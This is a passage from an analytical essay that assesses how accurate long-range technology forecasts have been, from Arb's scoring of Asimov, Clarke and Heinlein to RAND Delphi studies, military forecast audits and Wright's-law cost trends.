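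Arb marked each prediction as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or ambiguous, and counted near misses as ambiguous. The team recorded whether each prediction concerned what a technology could do, how technology would interact with the economy, or how it would interact with culture, and dropped predictions unrelated to technology. They also rated difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got 1 if people already generally knew it, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to base it on.

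Most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally assigned these the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. If those looked 50 years ahead on average, an undated prediction from 1960 would count as a forecast for 2010. This is workable, but the writers didn't set these deadlines themselves.

Even the dated predictions can be hard to score. Karnofsky kept only those that looked at least 30 years ahead. He includes Clarke's claim that robot explorers would be all over Mars "before this story is twice its present age", listing it as a prediction made in 1949 about 1983. But a story from 1949 would be twice its present age in 1983 only if Clarke wrote that line in 1966, when the story was 17 years old. He was apparently looking only 17 years ahead, so the prediction doesn't belong in the set.

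### The scores

The table shows how many predictions were correct, out of those that Arb could call right or wrong. In the last row, ambiguous predictions and near misses count as wrong.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All resolved | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| About what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
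| Difficult (rated 4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology, and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |
| All, with near misses counted as wrong | 23 of 66 (35%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 19 of 67 (28%) |

Asimov's 83% is based on only six predictions. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least five of six right about one time in nine. The totals are also slightly unstable, because Arb paid readers to find errors and kept correcting the data. Karnofsky writes that Asimov got "about half" right and that Heinlein was "closer to 35%", which doesn't quite match his own tables.

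All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than at predicting its effects. Together they were right 51% of the time about technical capabilities and 35% of the time about the economy and culture. Asimov had the largest gap, at 73% and 32%.

Heinlein's low total comes almost entirely from his difficult predictions. On the easier ones, all three scored nearly the same, between 42% and 45%. Oddly, Clarke and Asimov did slightly better on the difficult predictions than on the easier ones. This could be chance, or it could be hindsight, since the graders knew what had happened and could have rated predictions as more difficult because they came true. Arb's description of the top difficulty rating includes the word "prescient", which people normally use only for claims that came true.

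Individual predictions show more clearly what the percentages mean. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a crewed expedition would be in preparation. He also expected people to use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, a prediction Karnofsky thinks would have been impressive even in 2004. But he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and visitors to a 2014 World's Fair, which never took place, to watch ballet inside a revolving transparent cube. Scientific American credits him with coming close on world population, which he put at 6.5 billion when it was about 7.1 billion, and faults him for expecting underwater homes to become popular.

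Clarke predicted in 1964 that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. Many of his other hits were cautious, such as his 1950 prediction that the first craft to inspect the planets would be unmanned and would not try to land. Heinlein's hits include his prediction that there would be no time travel. He was also certain to be right once about the common cold, because he predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

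### Arguments over single grades

In a 1950 magazine article, Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." (cash on delivery) and would be yours when you paid for it. Arb took this to mean commercial trips to other planets and graded the prediction wrong. A reader objected that Heinlein meant only that the technology was within reach of anybody willing to fund it, in which case he was arguably right. Arb's data collector replied that people used C.O.D. for ordinary purchases, so "you" had to be a consumer and the trip had to be cheap. The reader answered that people don't need to be reminded to pay for something cheap.

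The science fiction writer John C. Wright sides with the reader in *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions* (2007). He gives the prediction a B because robot probes do travel to other planets and people have chosen not to pay for crewed expeditions. He also prints Heinlein's later comments, which support both sides. In 1966 Heinlein wrote, "And now we are paying for it and the cost is high", so he evidently thought government spaceflight counted. But in the same comment he predicted that space travel would be cheap by the end of the century.

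Changing this one grade would raise Heinlein's score only from 32% to 33%. Disputing the wording wouldn't turn most of his other failures into successes either. Wright set out to defend him against a critic who had called his predictions laughable, but still gave him four Ds in a row. One was for his 1950 prediction that a breakthrough in building would make every existing house obsolete within fifteen years.

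Other mistakes had favoured Heinlein. Arb's published data credited him with predicting that a giant radar net, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft across a continent. The same reader pointed out that autopilots are a different thing and would have called the prediction a miss. The data collector agreed to change the grade to ambiguous and offered the reader a $10 reward. One of the researchers recalled having the opposite problem, often smirking at a claim and then realising it had come true under another name.

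### Is the record "fine"?

Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky calls their record "fine", and finds Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. He argues that if even casual guesses about the distant future come true about half the time, careful forecasts of advanced AI deserve to be taken seriously. The novelists mostly guessed casually, giving no probabilities and hardly any reasoning, while people who now forecast advanced AI have surveyed hundreds of researchers and spent thousands of hours weighing arguments.

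The argument is effective against the view that long-range prediction is hopeless. It doesn't give the odds for any particular machine, because an average over telephones, satellites and Mars landings is weak evidence about an item that wasn't on the list. The scores also have no baseline. Karnofsky admits this and suggests that readers look through the predictions and judge for themselves how hard they were.

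Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Luu counts near misses as misses, so he thinks leaving them out of the calculation makes the writers look better. Luu would also have refused to grade some of the passages that Arb marked as right. One is only a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sports. Another is a prediction that the effects of waste and pollution would become more apparent, which is mostly a prediction that a visible trend would continue. Arb warned that the predictions were usually very vague and that almost none included a technology, a year and a measurement. Luu therefore thinks nobody should compare these scores with those for precise forecasts, but accepts that the three writers would still score well above the futurists.

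Loose grading can also lower a writer's score. One of the predictions counted against Clarke begins "One can imagine, perhaps before the end of this century" and describes factories that use fusion power to extract metals from seawater. Because Clarke wrote only that one can imagine such factories, a grader as strict as Luu might have dropped the passage, which would have raised Clarke's score very slightly.

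Another objection is that writers who guessed well may have been more likely to stay famous. One reader of the study argued that a novelist whose futures soon looked absurd could hardly have remained among the three most admired, and cited C. S. Lewis's space novels as books that suffered in this way. Asimov was also well known as a commentator on the future, and television programmes invited him to discuss it. But all three men were famous by the 1950s, long before most of their predictions could be checked. The bias is probably modest, but Karnofsky's sample isn't as free of it as he hoped.

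### Grading by machine

Scoring the three writers took Arb eight weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (2025), Jonny Spicer of Sage, an organisation that builds forecasting tools, tested whether language models could do part of that work. He tried the method on a single newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb's readers had found 14 predictions. In the run he reported, the model found 15, which matched ten of Arb's. The model split predictions more finely, so several of its predictions could match the same one of Arb's. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten.

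The four predictions that the model missed were about falling birth rates, policies to discourage births, a space station and a return to the Moon "in force". Spicer suspects that the model classed the first two as unrelated to technology and merged the others with similar remarks about space.

Spicer's results varied between runs. With GPT-4o, the first model he tried, he got as few as 6 predictions and as many as 17 from the same article, and with OpenAI's o1 he got between 12 and 17. He also adjusted his instructions a few times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's, so the seven out of ten partly reflects those adjustments. His models are old now, and newer ones would presumably be more consistent. But a model whose grades always matched Arb's would also repeat Arb's mistakes, such as the one about the radar net.

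### Four famous stories

Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a war in the 1950s in which aeroplanes drop what he calls atomic bombs. He took his physics from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In the novel, a scientist learns to release the energy of the atom in 1933. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had read the novel, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. The first atomic bombs fell in 1945, about a decade earlier than in the story.

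Wells's bomb works differently from a real atomic bomb, though. An airman arms it by biting through a celluloid stud and drops it over the side by hand. It then keeps erupting like a small volcano rather than exploding once, and releases half of its energy in the first 17 days. Wells also expected atomic engines to transform industry before anybody used the bombs, but the bombs came first. He deserves credit for seeing that atomic energy could destroy cities and leave the ground dangerous for years, but his novel would have misled a general about how the bomb would explode.

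E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines people who live alone in underground rooms and rarely meet. They talk to friends on the other side of the world through a glowing plate that shows their faces, and give ten-minute lectures to audiences they never see. When the main character switches off her isolation, she receives all the messages from the previous three minutes at once. Forster conveyed well how such a life might feel, but his equipment is Edwardian, with speaking tubes, pneumatic post and airships, and he gives no date.

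Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946) comes closer to the machines people now use. Most homes in the story have a "logic", which looks like a television set with a keyboard. It connects to a "tank", a building full of recorded information, and people use it for phone calls, weather forecasts, films and settling arguments. A manufacturing fault gives one logic some initiative, and it begins to help everybody with whatever they ask, including how to murder a wife without being caught and how to rob a bank. Nobody dares to turn the system off, because society can no longer run without it.

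Leinster foresaw a network in the home when the few electronic computers in existence filled whole rooms. He also foresaw a problem that AI companies now spend a lot of money on. But he gave no date or technical argument, and readers in 1946 had no obvious reason to take his story more seriously than the others in the magazine.

HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick and Clarke's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has been assessed more carefully than most fictional machines. In Clarke's novel, HAL starts work in January 1997. That year the computer scientist David Stork published *HAL's Legacy*, in which specialists compared HAL's abilities with those of real computers. They found that computers could match HAL in narrow, well-defined tasks such as chess, but were nowhere near it in conversation, common sense, general vision or lip-reading.

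Most of that gap has since closed. Programs now hold long conversations, describe images and plan their own work. In 2016, one from Oxford and Google DeepMind read lips better than a professional. HAL would get a far better grade today than in 1997 or in 2001, when most of the film takes place. The film's spaceflight would not get a far better grade, because the film shows a large base on the Moon and a crewed ship on its way to Jupiter, and nobody has yet flown to another planet.

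### Transport, energy and computing

Many writers imagined advanced spaceships but primitive computers. In Heinlein's *Starman Jones* (1953), the crew of a starship navigate by looking up figures in printed tables, converting them and feeding them into the ship's computer. When the tables disappear, the hero saves everyone because he has memorised them. In Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), set mostly in the twenty-first century, a young man who wants to identify a star from its catalogue number has to go to a library in London. One exception is Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958), about a society with so many pocket computers that people have forgotten how to multiply.

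Transport repeatedly fell short of predictions. The World Economic Forum (2018) reprints a 1923 article in which Gernsback proposed a "helicar", part helicopter and part automobile, as the only practical answer to New York's traffic, and had no doubt that it would arrive within the next few decades. In 1980 Heinlein thought self-supporting space colonies could be exporting power to Earth by 2000, though he said the American space programme would more likely dwindle.

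In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall took 28 technologies that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein had expected and estimated how far each had come. *Book Review* (2022) quotes his finding that the writers were "roughly on target, in most fields except transportation and space exploration". He gave industrial robots 100%, AI 80% and the global library 150%, because the internet had outdone what the writers promised. Undersea cities, a base on the Moon, and travel at 1,000 miles an hour for a cent a mile were still far from being achieved.

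Hall then compared these results with the energy that each technology would need. In a WhoWhatWhy interview, *Why Doesn't Our Technology Live Up to Our Science Fiction?*, he describes a stark relationship in which predictions generally came true if they needed less than about 10 kilowatts per person, and failed if they needed much more. Ten kilowatts is roughly what an American uses on average, counting fuel and industry as well as electricity. That is equal to ten small electric heaters running day and night.

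The figure rose by about 2% a year until it stopped growing in the 1970s. If it had kept rising at that rate, it would now be about 27 kilowatts. The difference would matter for flying cars, because a small two-seat helicopter burns fuel at roughly 300 kilowatts. Flying one for an hour a day averages about 13 kilowatts, more than an American now uses for everything.

Hall blames the flat line mostly on culture and politics. He says that people in rich countries grew comfortable and stopped striving, that activists turned them against nuclear power, and that regulations piled up. He also says that lawsuits and activism have drawn talented people away from inventing and building things. The Roots of Progress' *Progress, stagnation, and flying cars* points out that computing, the one technological revolution of the past 50 years, needed no more power than 1970s technology could supply. But its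 reviewer doubts Hall's account of the cultural change, and asks why comfortable people seeking fulfilment would campaign against technology instead of inventing things. A critic in Asia Times finds the link between energy and progress the book's best point, but distrusts Hall's claims about nanotechnology, partly because Hall also believes in cold fusion.

Hall's tally is weaker evidence than his graph suggests. He graded the technologies himself, already knowing which had failed, and 28 is a small sample, especially since several of them depend on cheap spaceflight. Some of his cases also have simpler explanations. Undersea cities wouldn't need an enormous amount of energy, but hardly anybody wants to live in one. Communications satellites succeeded even though rockets use a great deal of energy, because one launch can serve millions of people.

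The pattern seems real, and it can be explained without a cultural decline. For decades, engineers have made chips that use less and less energy to handle each piece of information. They can't cut the energy needed to move a passenger in the same way, because passengers don't get lighter. Mid-century writers had good reason to miss this difference. By 1962, a fifty-year-old had seen aircraft go from canvas biplanes to jet airliners, but most people had never seen a computer. Much of the period's fiction also took unlimited energy for granted, as *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum* points out. Predictions about vehicles are therefore probably less reliable than predictions about communications, in new stories as well as old ones.

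### The inventions nobody counted

Wells, Forster, Leinster and Clarke appear in almost every article about science fiction that came true. The four stories described here are famous partly because they look so good in hindsight, so they can't show how often science fiction is right. Somebody would have to count the failures as well to find that out.

Suppose science fiction writers have imagined 20,000 devices, and 200 of them closely resemble something people later built. An enthusiast could fill a book with those 200 genuine examples, but the hit rate would be only 1%. If writers had imagined only 400 devices, the hit rate would be 50%, but the book would be the same. A reader couldn't work out the hit rate from the book, even if it included another fifty successes.

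The number of hits is uncertain too, because people usually decide what counts as a hit after the event. Readers can match Forster's glowing plate to television, the video call or the tablet. They can match Leinster's tank to the internet if they ignore the fact that it is a building, or to a data centre if they take that into account. A fair count would require listing the important features of each device before looking for a match.

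Counting the misses may also be unfair to the writers. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* mentions alien invasions, death rays and murderous robots among the futures that people have been spared. Few writers meant these as predictions, so a low hit rate wouldn't discredit them, but it would help readers judge how much to conclude from finding an invention in a novel.

A reasonable start would be to draw a few hundred stories at random from old magazines, list every invention in them, and have graders check the list without knowing which stories had become famous. Until recently this would have taken years of reading. Language models should make it much faster, but Spicer tried his method only on an article in which Asimov stated his predictions explicitly. His main doubt was whether a model would do as well with texts that leave their predictions implicit, as nearly all fiction does.

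## Comparing with the record of organised technology forecasts

Kurzweil's and Asimov's scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well other people have done at similar tasks. Since the 1960s, governments, armies and research institutes have paid experts to forecast technology decades ahead, and a few researchers have checked the results. Their findings suggest that perhaps a third to a half of specific technology forecasts made ten or more years ahead come true, and that forecasts about computers and communications do much better than the rest. But the researchers counted success in very different ways, and their headline figures for long-range forecasts run from 14% to 76%.

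### The hundred innovations of 1967

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred innovations they called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities grade each innovation from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant one that might still happen. The two worst grades were 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?"). Albright counted an innovation as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

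This rule is fairly strict. If six judges gave an innovation a 2 and the other two gave it a 3, it would fail with an average of 2.25, although three quarters of the judges thought it had happened. But a different grader got a similar result. Albright's figure surprised the futurist Andy Hines, who had found that he, his colleagues and another futurist were right about 67% of the time. Hines graded the same hundred forecasts himself and decided that 49% had clearly come true by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

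The judges gave some of their highest grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, and satellite broadcasts directly to homes. They gave their lowest to human hibernation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and digging and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field.

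Some of this success came from broad wording. Kahn and Wiener predicted "pervasive business use of computers" without saying how many businesses or what for, so almost any later growth would have made them right. But they were just as vague about other subjects and did much worse.

### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that for each of their 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it had a great likelihood of arriving by 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". This could mean either that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or that they thought 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%.

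Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That means odds between one to five and five to one, or a probability between 17% and 83%. If all of the first hundred were more likely than these, each must have had a probability above 83%.

Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on either reading. If they gave 92 of the innovations a 65% chance each, the lowest figure Muehlhauser considers, and the other eight a 50% chance, they would have expected about 64 to arrive. If they gave the 92 an 85% chance each, they would have expected about 82.

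Karnofsky thinks that Muehlhauser's criticism is right but that people conclude too much from it. He notes that forecasters often get 40% to 50% of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they presented them as near certainties. In his view, overconfident forecasts can still be useful. A reader in 1967 who gave each of the hundred predictions on the list a 50% chance of coming true would have been well calibrated and would still have learned which inventions to watch. But readers could not have learned from the book itself that they should discount its confidence by half.

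Scoring the rest of the book in this way would be unfair, because most of it consists of scenarios built around what Kahn called a "surprise-free projection", an account of the future in which present trends continue and nothing very unexpected happens. Kahn and Wiener warned that such a projection could be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have a probability of much less than one in a hundred. If its probability is 0.5% and the other 999 futures share the remaining 99.5%, it is about five times as probable as the average alternative but still has a 99.5% chance of being wrong. They also suggested that the most surprising thing over twenty or thirty years would be an absence of surprises. A planner can use a surprise-free projection as a starting point, but Kahn did not mean it as a prediction.

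### Asking a panel

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as an arm of the US Air Force, tried to improve forecasts by questioning many experts. Its researchers had noticed that the loudest person in a meeting may win the argument, and that people are reluctant to change a stated opinion in front of colleagues. They therefore developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously and never meet. The organisers send round a summary of the answers, with the reasons for the more extreme ones, and the experts then answer again.

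Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, described the first published exercise of this kind. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, says that Asimov and Clarke both took part. Six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and future weapons, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs estimated the probability that each of 49 breakthroughs would arrive in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these answers to work out the year by which each expert thought a breakthrough had an even chance of having arrived. The median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1972 and 1988.

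The experts' answers moved closer together over the rounds. For chemical control of heredity, the middle half of the answers at first covered 51 years, from 1982 to 2033, and later only 26. For drugs that control personality, the median moved from 2050 to 2000 after the organisers clarified the question, so the first date probably reflected confusion about the question. But experts can converge on a wrong date. Dalkey reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that accuracy rises from round to round where researchers can check it. However, RAND's later experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could readily verify, and doing well on those doesn't show that a panel can date an invention forty years away.

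Later checks on the 1964 study disagree widely. Gordon lists 13 forecasts that were on target, including organ transplants, automatic translation and central data banks, and five big misses, including fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. That would give a hit rate of 72%, but he offers the list only as a quick review. One of his hits is oral contraceptives, which had been on sale in the United States since 1960. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, an article for RAND's own website, notes that the panel expected eight billion people by 2100, but the population had already reached 7.8 billion in 2020. The strictest check, by Mullins (2018) in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found that only 11 of 61 forecasts from the study succeeded, or 18%. Mullins required an event to happen near the predicted date, while Gordon mostly asked whether it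 had happened at all.

Participants in another Delphi forecast, from 1969, were harder on themselves than Gordon was. Kreling reports in *Should we trust the oracle?* that when researchers asked them to review their predictions years later, the participants found the predictions over-optimistic, and many had become disillusioned with the whole project.

Japan has used the method on a much larger scale. Roughly every five years since 1971, its government has asked thousands of scientists and engineers when they expect particular technologies to arrive over the next thirty years or so. The first survey covered more than 600 developments. About two decades later, the organisers found that a little over a quarter had fully happened and roughly two thirds had happened at least in part. The panel's record could therefore look poor or rather good, depending on how much credit a grader gives for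 partial success.

### The larger counts

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, examined predictions that Americans made in those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical knowledge improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the specific subject made no difference. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Arb Research later found the same gap in predictions by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

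The largest count comes from the Tauri Group, an American consultancy that later became part of the firm Bryce. It began with about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense. According to the website New Space Economy, it extended the work in 2012 to 300 documents, extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from them, and was able to establish the outcomes of 1,055. In 2018 Mullins, who had led the 2012 study, did another for Muehlhauser, using only forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. This study covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and drew on 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and the RAND study. It established the outcomes of 435 forecasts.

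The analysts allowed an error of 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction. For example, a forecast made in 1970 for 2000 counted as a success if the event happened between 1991 and 2009. By this rule, 35% of the forecasts in the 2018 study succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. Twelve of 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000* succeeded (38%), which is close to Albright's result.

Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts about land warfare in 2020 from five sets of writings from the 1990s, one of them a thriller by Ralph Peters, a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them grading each one. The average grade was 0.76. In 2025, Kott and Perconti told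 a NATO audience that accuracy was "76% or better", depending on the definition.

Kott and Perconti generously counted a forecast as entirely true if any technologically developed country had built and tested a working system, was selling it, or was using it even as an experiment. This was sensible, because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it, and they wanted to judge the technology separately from the politics. But some of the forecasts were also easy, such as the one that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions, which Soviet tanks could already do in the 1980s. (The RAND panel made a similar mistake in 1964, when it predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka was already more than twenty years old.) Kott and Perconti's highest figure, 89%, includes any forecast that pointed to a field where researchers had made real progress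 and were still working, so a 1964 forecast of fusion power by 1990 would qualify as a success.

### Why the percentages don't compare

Suppose somebody predicted in 1990 that an army would have robot scouts in 2020, and one army began using an experimental robot scout in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true because the machine existed by 2020, but Mullins would count it as a failure because the machine came 15 years early and Mullins's rule allows only nine.

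| Graders | Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | up to 33 | average grade of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Japanese survey organisers | over 600 | up to about 30 | fully happened | over a quarter |
| Tauri Group, first study | about 300 in all | 11 or more | happened near the date | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 or more | happened near the date | 35% |
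| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 30 | working system exists, with partial credit | 76% |

The results in the third and fourth rows were produced with the same rule at similar horizons, yet one is more than twice the other. The choice of documents is probably an important reason for the difference. The 2018 study used reports that its funder had selected partly for their analytical rigour, and included population forecasts, which are easier to get right than most.

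The graders also differed in what they left out. Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements and removed every "possibly" and "if" from those they kept, so a forecast that something "may" happen was graded as a forecast that it "will". Mullins could verify only 57% of the usable forecasts, and the accuracy of the rest is unknown. None of the studies includes a systematic count of the important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, since an army can lose a war to a weapon it did not foresee.

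Most of the studies also lack a convincing baseline. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, by spreading the guesses and the events evenly over several decades. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find this convincing. Mullins also wrongly concluded that every method beat guessing, although forecasts from expert panels succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical tests hadn't shown that any method was worse than guessing, but Mullins treated this as evidence that they were all better.

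### What made forecasts more accurate

The subject of a forecast made the most consistent difference to its accuracy. In Albright's results, forecasts about computers did better than those about everything else by at least 30 percentage points. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for technologies that collect or handle information and 0.65 for those that mainly have physical effects, such as guns, armour and vehicles. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which reported the Tauri Group's first results, also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This fits Hall's finding that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were roughly right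 except about transport and space.

This difference makes Kurzweil's record look worse. He wrote largely about computing, the field with the highest success rate, but Armstrong's assessors rated only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019 as true or weakly true. In his defence, his predictions were much more specific than "pervasive business use of computers".

The evidence on time horizon is less clear. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% or 39% of the time, and longer ones only 14%. In the 2018 study, however, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 36% of the time, and those for exactly ten years 34%. Most of the loss of accuracy may happen within the first decade. The rule also favours long forecasts, since it allows an error of nine years in a thirty-year forecast but only three years in a ten-year one.

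Forecasts of world politics suggest that how quickly accuracy falls with time depends on the subject. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined expert predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Accuracy fell faster on subjects where expertise gave no advantage even in the short run.

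Forecasts based on measured trends generally did better than those based on opinion. In the 2018 study, numerical trend forecasts succeeded 48% of the time and expert panels 16%. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, while half of the trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban population. The gap may exist mostly because city populations are easier to predict than scientific breakthroughs. But Fye and colleagues also found that numerical methods did better when they looked only at technology. They add that expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened, while numerical methods were best at predicting when events would happen.

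Mullins's finding that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late deserves some caution, because it is based only on the 236 forecasts for which the predicted event had happened. A forecast of fusion power by 1990 is already more than thirty years too early, but it is left out because nobody can yet say how late fusion will be. Including such cases would make forecasters look more optimistic.

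A reader who knows nothing else about a specific forecast 20 or 30 years ahead could reasonably start by giving it about a 40% chance of coming true by the stated date. That estimate should be higher if the forecast concerns computing and extends a measured trend, and lower if it concerns vehicles, energy or how people will live, or if it has to be right to within a few years.

### Forecasts that something is impossible

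Enthusiasts often respond to such figures by listing sceptics who were wrong. Shortly before the Wright brothers flew in 1903, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a practical flying machine would need some new metal or new force. In 1933, nine years before the first nuclear reactor ran, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine".

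Clarke discussed both men in *Profiles of the Future* and distinguished two kinds of mistake. A "failure of nerve" happens when somebody has all the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. He put Newcomb in this group, because gliders already worked and engines were getting lighter. A "failure of imagination" happens when somebody doesn't allow for the discovery of an essential fact that is still unknown. Rutherford's mistake was of this kind, because nuclear fission wasn't discovered until the end of 1938.

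The distinction helps in reading a sceptic's argument. Newcomb claimed that known materials and engines were not good enough, which better ones could disprove. A physicist who says that a perpetual motion machine is impossible is relying on the conservation of energy, which no improvement in engineering will change. Clarke's categories are much harder to use for deciding who is right at the time. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and most physicists soon rejected the claim. Believers could have accused these physicists of either failure, even though the physicists were right.

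Hardly anybody collects cases like that one. Muehlhauser points out that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old predictions that look prescient, while people who think it doesn't list a few that failed badly. A list of sceptics' blunders is selective in the same way, because it leaves out everyone who correctly said that an invention would not arrive. Those people are easily forgotten, since nothing happened to remind anyone of them.

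Kahn and Wiener listed a hundred likely innovations and ten radical possibilities, including antigravity, interstellar travel and life expectancy of more than 150 years. They did not believe any of the ten would occur by 2000, and none did. A critic in 1967 who rejected every item on the main list would also have been right more often than not, at least by Albright's count. Of these researchers, only Wise directly compared predictions of change with predictions of no change, and he found no significant difference in accuracy.

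## Deciding whether a trend can be extended

Forecasts about computers did better than most others, probably because forecasters had a measured trend to extend. Moravec and Kurzweil also extended a trend to calculate when a cheap computer would match the brain. But Toffler had measured trends too, and several of them stopped around the time he published. Since about 2010, researchers have used the price histories of dozens of products, from transistors to beer, to test how far forecasters can rely on such trends. They found that cost forecasts are fairly reliable if they come with a wide margin of error.

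### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, pointed out that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the doubling time later lengthened to 18 months and then to two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year:

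cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−rt)

If r is 0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in seven years.

Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, had described a different pattern in 1936. He found that the cost of an aeroplane fell as its manufacturer made more of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright looked only at better ways of making a fixed design, but later researchers have applied his formula to whole technologies:

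cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of the total amount ever produced cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−w). In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) estimated w at 0.34 from 4,405 rocket launches, so each doubling of the total payload sent into space cut the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit by about 21%. At 20% per doubling, halving a cost takes a little over three doublings, which means the industry has to make nearly eight times as much as it has already made. A new industry can do that in a few years, but an old one may never do it.

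Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data on cost and production. They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only the data available in some past year and comparing it with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind.

The two laws performed alike because, as Devendra Sahal had suggested decades earlier, both formulas give the same curve when cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year. For example, if cumulative production doubles every five years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 4.4% a year, and nobody can tell from the prices whether time or production is responsible. Nagy and colleagues found roughly steady percentage growth in almost every industry they examined. A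 later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also put Wright's law only slightly ahead, and found that when one law was badly wrong, the other usually was too.

The economist William Nordhaus combined the two laws into one formula. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. A more flexible formula can fit chance variations in past data, which won't repeat. Nagy and colleagues also found that accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

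### How large the errors are

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wrong a forecast based on Moore's law is likely to be. They collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. The rates varied widely. Transistors got about 39% cheaper each year, solar panels 10% and American milk 2%.

They assumed that every technology follows what statisticians call a random walk with drift:

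log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

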